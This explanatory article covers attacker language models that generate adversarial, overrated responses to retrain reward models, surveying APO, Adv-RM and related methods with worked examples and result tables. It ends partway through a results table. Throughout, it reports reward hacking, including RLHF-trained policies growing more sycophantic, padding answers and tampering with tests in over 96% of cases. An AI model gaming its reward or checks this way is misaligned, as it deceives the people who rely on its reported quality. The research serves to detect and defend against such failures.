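# Attacker language models that generate adversarial responses for training reward models

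## Reward models and the problem of labelling an overrated response

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good a human judge would find the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. They collect a limited set of human comparisons, train the network to predict them, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from the network. However, the network also gives high scores to some bad responses, and an assistant trained on its scores tends to produce more of them.

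Since 2023 several research groups have tried to find overrated responses in advance by training or steering a language model, the attacker, to write them. They use these responses to retrain the reward model or to build a detector that works alongside it. High-scoring text is easy to produce, but it is hard to tell without asking a person that a particular high-scoring response is bad. The schemes differ mainly in how they determine this.

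### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response an annotator chose and which they rejected. Nobody tells the network what score either response deserves. Training has to find scores that fit the choices, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Writing r for the score:

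P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the network scores one answer 3 and another answer 1. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. The loss on the pair is 0.13 if the annotator chose that answer and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other one.

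During training, each pair pulls on the score gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. In the carpet example, the strength is 0.12 when the network scores the annotator's choice higher and 0.88 when it scores the other response higher, so a confident mistake pulls about seven times as hard as a confident success. Overrated responses are therefore potent training data, but a good response mistakenly labelled "rejected" pulls just as hard in the wrong direction.

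The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 3 means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The loss also constrains the network only through the pairs in the dataset, so its behaviour on unfamiliar text depends on how well it generalises. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss generalise poorly to unseen inputs. They attributed much of this to wide variation in the magnitudes of the network's hidden states, and showed that a more robust reward model also produced a better policy.

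### Why optimising the score goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the finished reward model as a training signal. The language model in training is the policy. It begins as a copy of a starting model, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers, and training adjusts it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

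The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. Take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, spells out what follows for any two outputs, with p₀ for the starting model's probabilities and p for the optimal policy's:

p(A) / p(B) = (p₀(A) / p₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

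The right-hand side does not include true quality, so if the reward model overrates A by enough, the optimal policy favours A however bad A is.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how such a response can escape notice. A model gives three responses to a prompt with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly but puts the rare, worst one on top, because that response triggers a spurious component of the score. A check on ordinary samples would find the reward model informative, since the error comes up only once in fifty. By the ratio above, though, the bad response becomes more likely than a common one once its score is higher by more than 3.2 times β.

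Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward score while the true quality of its responses stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to poor coverage in the reward model's training data. Early in training, a higher score mostly means a better response, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of responses that were rare in that data, and superficial features dominate their scores. Length is the standard example. If longer answers were usually better in the preference data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

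In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. The practical question is therefore how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the true reward falls.

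Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested whether it kept to correct answers when the user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% before RLHF to 67.6% after. The same training raised its helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2. In mathematics, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports policies that reached near-perfect scores from process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. About 43% of the gain in reward came from style.

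The KL penalty is the traditional defence. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, it reduced sycophancy to 53.8% but also lowered helpfulness by nine points. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits how far the policy can move, and so how much damage a faulty score can do, without correcting the fault. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty.

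The remaining option is to repair the reward model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) thought that a better reward model could in principle remove the loopholes. In their view, whether this would work in practice was one of the biggest open questions about the whole approach, and possibly its greatest weakness.

### A simulation in which true quality is known

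Studying overrated responses requires a measure of true quality, but collecting enough human labels costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen. They trained much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold model then scored the results. Because the optimisation had never used the gold score directly, any divergence between the two scores revealed the proxy's errors.

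The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a captures the early gains and b the later losses, so that the peak comes at d = a / 2b. For reinforcement learning the last term was b × log d. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance and acted like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

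The setup is still in use at larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. The score grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but the square-root-log term by only 1.4. By the same theory, the distance that a policy can safely move from its starting model grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

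Collecting more ordinary data therefore does little to fix the problem. But the theory covers only the case where whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. An attacker collects data adaptively, since it picks responses that the reward model gets wrong. The slow rate may not apply to an attacker, but the theory doesn't show that an attacker does better.

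The simulation has limits that bear on several of the results to come. It treats a gold model's score as the truth, so it leaves out errors that separate human labels from what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this, and also worried that correlations between reward models might keep the findings from carrying over to real settings. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard for their simulation, and elsewhere in the paper they got the same model to give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Such errors do no harm within the simulation, where the gold score counts as the truth, but they make agreement with a gold model weaker evidence than agreement with people.

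### Two facts, one of them missing

Bukharin and colleagues define a successful attack by two inequalities. For some prompt there are responses A and B such that

target score of A > target score of B, and true quality of A < true quality of B

The target is the reward model under attack, and A is the overrated response. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, similarly require that the response clearly belong to a known class, preferred or non-preferred, and that the reward model's score contradict that class. Their conditions also cover good responses that score too low.

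Running the target reward model on both responses settles the first inequality. It doesn't settle the second, because an excellent answer and a hack can receive the same high score. Optimising harder for the score doesn't reliably produce hacks either. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. On held-out prompts, about 8% of its responses met both conditions. Many of the responses were good ones with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Labelling all such responses as rejected would teach the reward model to penalise good answers, and the effect would be strong because the Bradley-Terry loss produces large gradients when the model confidently disagrees with a label.

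The idea of searching for overrated cases is older than RLHF for chat assistants, and the original proposal relied on people to label those cases. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system is in effect the adversary of its reward function, and that the two are unequal because the system searches for weaknesses while the reward function stays fixed. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for scenarios that the system rated highly "but that a human labels as low reward". They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them, and added that the checking agent would have to be the more powerful of the two. They gave the proposal one paragraph in a list of preliminary ideas and did not build it. Bukharin and colleagues point out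 that the human labels would have made it expensive and difficult.

The schemes that researchers have since built put an automatic quality check in the human's place. They use five kinds:

- Where the response came from. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, the policy is its own attacker, and its samples count as worse than an annotated "golden" answer to the same prompt.
- A second reward model. Adv-RM, the scheme of Bukharin and colleagues, rewards an attacker for responses that the target scores highly and another reward model scores low, which fails if both models make the same mistake.
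- A generator trained on reversed preferences. In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang swap the chosen and rejected labels and train a model on the result, on the presumption that what it writes will be bad even when the target likes it.
- The reward model's internal activations. Beigi and colleagues train a classifier to tell real quality from exploitation by the pattern of activity inside the target, just before that pattern is reduced to a score.
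- A reference solution. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, compare each step of a mathematical argument with a known correct one, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, likewise work with grade-school problems whose answers a program can check, a resource that most requests to a chat assistant lack.

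## Adversarial Preference Optimization: the policy as its own attacker

When a policy in training starts to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, the usual remedy is to pay annotators to compare the new responses. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* instead collects one good ("golden") response to each prompt in advance and automatically labels the policy's current response as worse. The method has no separate attacker because the policy is already being trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

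### The game and its two constraints

The policy π and the reward model r push the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over r, max over π: average r(policy's responses) − average r(golden responses)

The policy can change only the first term, so it tries to write responses that score higher. The reward model lowers the whole expression by scoring golden responses up and the policy's responses down. Two constraints limit how far each side can go:

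KL(π ‖ starting model) < η₁ and KL(P ‖ Q) < η₂

The first constraint is the usual KL penalty, written as a limit. The second applies to the reward model. P is the probability that a person prefers one response to another, and Q is the reward model's prediction of that probability. This constraint lets the reward model lower the scores of the policy's responses only while it still predicts human choices reasonably well.

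KL divergence is not symmetric. It is an average over the first of its two distributions, so in each constraint the researchers put first the distribution they had samples from. In one constraint this is the policy π, from which they can draw as many responses as they like. In the other it is the human preference distribution P, for which they have a set of recorded choices.

With the policy held fixed, the reward model's task is to maximise the average of r(golden) − r(sample). The researchers found training more stable when they put these pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss instead, with the golden response as "chosen" and the policy's sample as "rejected". The constraint on human preferences also turns into something simple. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of −log Q over human choices, minus the entropy of those choices, which training cannot affect. The part that remains is the ordinary Bradley-Terry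 loss on the original preference data. The reward model therefore minimises

loss(golden, sample) + β₂ × loss(chosen, rejected)

where β₂ sets the weight of the human comparisons. Writing a golden answer costs more than comparing two existing ones, so the researchers expect the golden set to be the smaller of the two in practice. They found that β₂ had to be fairly large to stop the reward model from overfitting to it.

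One round of APO then goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt that has a golden answer, and each response forms a pair with that answer.
2. The reward model trains on these pairs and on the human comparisons, using the combined loss.
3. The policy writes responses to a separate set of prompts, and the updated reward model scores them.
4. The policy trains on the scored responses by any standard method, and the next round begins with the new policy.

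The loss has the largest gradient on pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Most of the correction therefore comes from samples that score higher than the golden answer, even though the first step does not specifically select overrated responses. Some of these samples exploit flaws in the reward model, but others may be better than the golden answer.

### The likeness to generative adversarial networks

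APO has the structure of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The policy is the generator, the reward model is the discriminator trained to detect the generator's fakes, and the golden responses are the real data. APO most closely resembles the Wasserstein GAN. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. It also equals the largest difference in average score between them that any scoring function can produce, if the score can change no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes (a Lipschitz condition).

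APO's objective has the same form but doesn't limit how steeply the reward model's score can change. Multiplying every score by ten would make the gap ten times as large without changing the two distributions, so the gap is not a distance between them. The Bradley-Terry loss removes most of the pressure to inflate the gap, because a pair whose scores are already far apart in the right order has almost no effect on training. When the researchers trained on the raw score difference instead, the reward model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.9% and its calibration error doubled.

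APO also differs from a GAN in that it needs a reward model that still judges quality after several rounds of the game. Developers of a GAN usually want the generator and can throw the discriminator away.

### Early results on 7-billion-parameter models

The experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which annotators chose between two replies to the same dialogue. The researchers trained reward models on about 20,000 of these comparisons and set aside the prompts from another 66,000 for training policies. They started with two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and Alpaca2, a LLaMA-2 model that they fine-tuned on the same instructions.

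The researchers lacked annotation resources, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the golden responses. About 5,000 requests failed because the dialogues broke OpenAI's content policy, and the researchers used stock refusals for those. When GPT-4 refused in a single line, they asked it why and used the fuller reply. For 1,700 prompts that still had no answer, they took the better reply from the original dataset. A reward model can learn to recognise a stock refusal by its wording alone, whether or not refusing was the best response.

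They measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons and its calibration error, the average difference between the probability it predicted and how often its predictions were correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 20,000 human comparisons | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1 (samples from Alpaca) | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
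| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Further training without golden pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Golden pairs without human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| All 86,000 human comparisons | 72.3% | 0.010 |

APO made the reward model more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. Further training on the human comparisons alone hardly helped, so the golden pairs account for the gain. However, using four times as many human comparisons helped about twice as much as three rounds of APO. All of these figures come from ordinary pairs of replies. The evaluation did not measure how easily a policy could still find responses that the reward model overrates, which an adversarial scheme should make harder.

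The researchers then trained policies with three methods. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring of its own samples. RRHF trains it to give better-scoring responses higher probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the difference in probability between preferred and rejected responses, relative to the starting model. The researchers scored the results with a reward model trained on all the human comparisons.

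| Starting model | Method | With baseline reward model | With APO reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Rejection sampling | 1.204 | 1.251 |
| Alpaca | RRHF | 1.338 | 1.543 |
| Alpaca | DPO | 1.842 | 1.916 |
| Alpaca2 | Rejection sampling | 1.231 | 1.267 |
| Alpaca2 | RRHF | 1.746 | 1.813 |
| Alpaca2 | DPO | 1.921 | 2.085 |

APO improved every combination. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO policy's win rate against untrained Alpaca2 rose from 68.9% to 74.2%, and RRHF's from 62.8% to 69.6%. Rejection sampling gained less than one percentage point. Human annotators, who compared responses to 100 prompts, also favoured the APO versions.

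It is less clear that the game produced these gains. The researchers ran DPO and RRHF for only the first round, when the reward model trains on samples from the starting model and has not yet trained on responses from any policy optimised against it. Only rejection sampling, the weakest of the three methods, ran for three rounds. APO's advantage widened from round to round in those runs, which is the best evidence that adapting the reward model to the policy helped. The researchers left out PPO because it was too slow on their hardware.

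GPT-4's answers also gave the APO reward models information that the baseline lacked. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the starting models directly on the golden responses. RRHF and DPO with APO reached higher scores, so they concluded that APO made better use of those responses. The results support this only in part. Alpaca scored 1.670 after direct fine-tuning, higher than it did with RRHF and APO. DPO with APO scored higher than direct fine-tuning, but so did DPO with the baseline reward model, without any golden responses.

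### When the label stops being true

In a GAN the labels are always correct, because a generated picture is fake however good it looks. APO also labels responses by their source, but it takes the policy's responses to be worse, which they may not be. This assumption is mostly right early in training, since a 7-billion-parameter model seldom writes a better response than GPT-4, but it becomes less accurate as the policy improves.

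Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what a reward model learns from such labels. For a given prompt, the score that minimises the golden-versus-sample loss is

r(y) = log(p_gold(y) / p_policy(y)) + a constant

where p_gold and p_policy are the probabilities that each source produces response y. The reason is a matter of counting. Responses A and B meet as golden A against sampled B with probability p_gold(A) × p_policy(B), and the other way round with probability p_gold(B) × p_policy(A). The Bradley-Terry loss sets the score gap to the logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers. Quality does not enter into it.

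In their example, 80% of golden responses are of type A and 20% are of type B, while the policy has the proportions reversed. The score gap is log 16, or about 2.8, in favour of A. If the policy learns to write A 80% of the time, the gap falls to zero and the score no longer distinguishes the two types. If A really is the better type and the policy goes on to write it 90% of the time, the gap becomes log((0.8/0.9) / (0.2/0.1)), or about −0.8. The reward model then scores B higher, which pushes the policy back towards the golden responses even though it has improved on them.

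The formula assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any score. With limited data, a reward model may separate the two sources by some accidental difference. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes this problem in robotics, where a discriminator that can no longer distinguish a competent robot from an expert by its behaviour may rely on irrelevant details of the scene, such as the lighting. In text, the equivalent of these details is the other model's style. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), which also uses the Helpful and Harmless data, warns that a reward model trained on demonstrations against policy samples may detect which model wrote a response.

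APO's defence is the second term of the loss, which uses the human comparisons. In the table of reward models, accuracy without that term fell to 56.6%, well below the baseline and not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers judged that reward model too poor to train a policy with. The source of a response was a bad guide to which response people preferred, even in the first round, when that label should have been most reliable.

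The combined loss behaves better because it preserves the annotators' ranking of the responses they compared. Once the policy matches the golden responses, each pair of responses appears equally often in both orders, so the first term is lowest when their scores are equal. The second term is lowest at the score gap that the annotators' choices imply. The sum is lowest between these two points, so the gap is smaller but still favors the response the annotators preferred.

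That protection is weak for kinds of response that the human comparisons don't cover, which is where reward hacking tends to occur. There the label of origin has more influence on the score, and the reward model can mark down a good response because no golden response resembles it. The first term also gives the reward model no reason to penalise a fault that the golden responses share with the policy's. If both flatter the user equally often, for example, flattery does not help to tell them apart.

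Other researchers have changed the labels. Xu and Denil treat the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Their loss first counts all the outputs as failures, then subtracts the part that the successes would have contributed, which it estimates from the expert's examples and an assumed success rate. On robot manipulation tasks this did much better than ordinary adversarial imitation, but someone has to supply the success rate. Sun and van der Schaar take both sides of each pair from the same family of models, so that style is less of a clue to which is which. They label samples from the starting model as worse than samples from a version fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

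*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lets the critic declare a tie. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and gets 1 point for picking the expert's. As the policy approaches the expert, a critic that must choose can only guess, and its verdicts become noise. Declaring a tie therefore earns about 0.55 points, slightly more than the average of 0.5 from guessing, so the critic scores better by declaring a tie when it cannot tell the answers apart. On a set of math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the tie option and 38.6% without it. The difference is close to the margin of error, about two points on each figure.

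### What later co-training adds

The case for updating the reward model during training has strengthened since APO. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator with the golden-versus-sample loss alone, using golden responses from GPT-5-Chat. When they trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the policy began to hack it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps when they kept training the discriminator alongside the policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise reports that refitting a discriminator during training suppressed a length exploit.

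Ye and colleagues did not need human comparisons because they were doing distillation, training a small model to write like GPT-5-Chat. For that purpose, the right label for a response is the model that wrote it. But the resulting discriminator might not predict what people prefer, as APO's experiment without human comparisons suggests.

During co-training, a discriminator trained only on the latest samples can stop detecting earlier faults. Ma and colleagues tracked one over 748 updates of the same distillation method. Its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%, when it scored most of the student's responses above the teacher's. Filling half of each batch with older pairs reduced the six drops to one and improved the final policies by one to two percentage points. APO draws new samples from the current policy in every round, so it may have the same problem.

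Wang and colleagues warn of a more serious failure in their April 2026 survey. If a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other without outside information, they can come to rely on the same shortcuts, and training then stabilises the errors it was meant to remove. They recommend either human preference data or adversarial competition as a safeguard, cite APO as an example of competition, and list min-max training as a direction for future work. But APO's own results suggest that the two safeguards are not interchangeable. Competition without the human comparisons produced its worst reward model, and competition against golden responses cannot expose errors in those responses.

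### Adding a reward that can be checked

Outside information can also come from a program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, published in July, combine a discriminator with an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests:

reward = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

D is the discriminator's probability that the response came from the demonstrations, which are usually human-written. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, and the only policy responses it trains on are those that pass the check. Its label marks a response's source rather than its quality, so the label stays correct however good the policy becomes. If the policy matches the demonstrations exactly, the ideal discriminator gives every response a probability of one half. The reward is then half the result of the check, so a correct response still gets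 a higher reward than an incorrect one.

The researchers tested the method on arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately weak check. The model had to return a solution file and a test file, and could pass by tampering with the tests. Policies trained on the check alone tampered in more than 96% of cases under each of the three KL penalties tested. With the discriminator, the rate was about 1%, and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. Tampering did appear briefly around step 30. The researchers think that once it became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's work and the reward for it collapsed.

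This result is better than the theory predicts, given that about 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering. An ideal discriminator favours whatever is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's output, so it should have rewarded a policy that tampered in 1% of cases for tampering more. So the experiment does not show that a discriminator will reliably remove a fault that its demonstrations contain.

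The gains extended to tasks without obvious cheating. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as a human programmer's. A policy trained on the tests alone rewrote whole programs. In story writing, where another language model's preference served as the check, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. The discriminator had to read summaries of the stories, because when it read the full text it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training.

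The discriminator withholds reward from suspicious responses, but the check itself remains as easy to fool as before. Damani and colleagues also report that stabilizing training took considerable engineering effort, and their method needs both a check and a fair number of demonstrations. Where no such check exists, Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead.

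## Adv-RM: training an attacker against two reward models

Two reward models can agree about ordinary responses but give very different scores to unusual ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, varying only the random seeds. On held-out data similar to the training data, the models' accuracies differed by only about a percentage point. But when one model was used to select the highest-scoring of many responses, models from a different pretraining run gave that response a much lower score.

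In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They use this gap in scores as their quality check and treat the responses as bad without asking a person to judge them.

### The attack objective

Different reward models use different scales, so Adv-RM first normalises each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The target's normalised score is r₁, and the second model's is r₂.

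An obvious objective would be to maximise the disagreement between the two, subject to a high score from the target. Bukharin and colleagues considered this and saw a problem with it. If the target scores a response 3 and the second model scores it 1.5, the models disagree by a lot, but both rate the response well above average. An attacker could earn its reward from excellent responses. They therefore gave the second model's score a much larger weight:

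maximise the average of r₁ − λ × r₂, subject to r₁ > T

T is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The experiments tested λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, the attacker gains as much from lowering the second model's score by one point as from raising the target's by ten. The constraint stops the attacker from sacrificing the target's score altogether.

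Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so the constraint becomes part of the reward:

- if r₁ > T, the attack reward is r₁ − λ × r₂
- otherwise, the attack reward is r₁ − 25

The paper writes the second case as r₁ − C and lists C = −25 among its settings. Taken literally, this would add 25 points to the reward of every response that misses the threshold. The paper says C is meant to make those responses earn less than the others, so the formula here uses a penalty of 25.

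Suppose that someone again asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, that λ is 10 and that T is 0. The attacker writes three responses:

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated: sensible advice with a paragraph of gibberish in the middle | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 + 25 = 26.5 |
| Good: clear, correct advice | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 − 18 = −16 |
| Below the threshold: gibberish throughout | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |

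The good response has the highest score from the target but gets a much lower reward than the overrated one. The pure gibberish gets the lowest reward, but without the threshold its reward would have been the highest, at −0.5 + 30 = 29.5.

The penalty does not guarantee that order. A response that both models score 3 would receive 3 − 30 = −27, slightly less than the gibberish. Scores that high are rare among ordinary responses, so this probably matters little.

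### Training and filtering

The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It writes four responses to each prompt, and RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three. Training makes responses above that average more likely and those below it less likely. If the attacker had written only the three responses in the table, the overrated one would score about 47 points above the average of the other two, the good one 16.5 points below the average of its other two, and the gibberish about 31 points below.

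The algorithm needs only the two reward models' scores, not access to their internals. Training one attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, the same time as ordinary policy training on that hardware.

Bukharin and colleagues collect the attacker's responses from throughout training, including early ones that are still quite ordinary. They then keep only responses whose target score exceeds T and whose value of r₁ − λ × r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If the starting model's values of r₁ − λ × r₂ were normally distributed, 2.5% of its responses would meet the second condition.

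With λ = 10, the second condition depends almost entirely on the second model's score, so it mainly requires that score to be very low rather than measuring disagreement between the models. If the two models' scores on ordinary responses are positively correlated, the weighted difference has a standard deviation between 9 and 10, which puts the cut-off at about 18 to 20 points. A response that the target scores 1.5 then passes only if the second model scores it below about −1.6 to −1.8. The overrated response in the example passes easily.

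### Whether disagreement indicates low quality

The scheme works only if the second model is usually right when the two disagree. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in their simulation, where Nemotron 70B, the gold reward model, relabelled a set of human preference pairs. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, using different random seeds to order the data, and measured how the disagreement between the two models correlated with the gold score.

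On ordinary samples from the starting model, the correlation between quality and disagreement between the two reward models was only −0.05. On the attacker's samples, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. The target reward model's scores were similar in the two sets, so they do not explain the change.

This supports using extreme disagreement to choose bad examples from an attacker's output, although a correlation of −0.70 corresponds to only about half of the variation in gold score, so errors on individual responses are still possible. The result does not support subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training, because most of a policy's responses are ordinary, and on those the penalty would be close to noise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts a similar, earlier finding by Gleave and Irving that the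 estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the plain disagreement and the weighted difference, so it is unclear which they correlated with the gold score. The plain disagreement seems more likely, because the weighted difference is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed, and a model trained on gold labels should predict the gold score of ordinary responses better than a correlation of −0.05 implies.

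### Success in the simulation

Bukharin and colleagues used two criteria for a successful attack. Under the standard criterion, the target scores response A above response B, while the gold model scores A below B. When the two responses are similar, small scoring errors can satisfy this criterion by chance. The strict criterion avoids this problem by comparing the attack with the starting model's typical responses. The target must score the attack above its average score for those responses, and the gold model must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average for them. The paper describes this as the bottom 5%, though in a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

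They compared Adv-RM with two older methods of attacking text classifiers and with plain over-optimisation. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. StyleAdv rewrites a response in another style, and here a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the rewriting, in styles that included Shakespearean English and biblical prose. Over-optimisation is the baseline from the first section, a policy trained against the target for too long. Each success rate covers 128 prompts:

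| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

TextFooler's results show why the strict criterion is useful. Its synonym swaps sometimes made a response slightly worse while slightly raising its target score, which meets the standard criterion, but they never produced a response that the gold model scored as very bad.

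The comparison favours Adv-RM in one respect, because it used the second reward model both to train the attacker and to choose its best attempt. For each prompt, it generated four attacks and submitted the one with the largest weighted difference. The other methods had no comparable measure of attack quality. Their low rates therefore reflect how little one can learn from the target's score alone more than they reflect the weakness of synonym or style changes.

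The second model was also trained on labels from the gold model, so a response that it scored very low was likely to get a low gold score too. An ordinary reward model has no such link to the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict.

Bukharin and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time and measured the strict success rate:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% |
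| Without the filter | 73.27% |
| With equal weights for the two reward models | 16.41% |
| Without the threshold on the target's score | 0% |

These results match the arithmetic of the worked example. Without the threshold, an attacker can get a large reward for text that both models score very low, and such text is bad but not overrated. With equal weights, the attacker can get a reward for good responses that the target scores even higher than the second model does. The filter matters less, since nearly three-quarters of unfiltered responses met the strict criterion.

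### Attacks on released reward models

The next experiment targeted three large, publicly available reward models: Skywork 27B, Nemotron 70B (the gold model of the simulation) and Nemotron 340B. All three did well on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses, scoring 93.8, 94.1 and 92.0 out of 100 respectively (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The second reward model was Nemotron 70B for the attacks on Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B, and an unnamed in-house model for the attack on Nemotron 70B.

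This setting has no gold model, so Bukharin and colleagues used three kinds of judge and applied only the standard criterion. Four human annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which response, and they could mark two responses as similar in quality. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged pairs from 128 held-out prompts. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

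| Target | Method | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B | Over-optimisation | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
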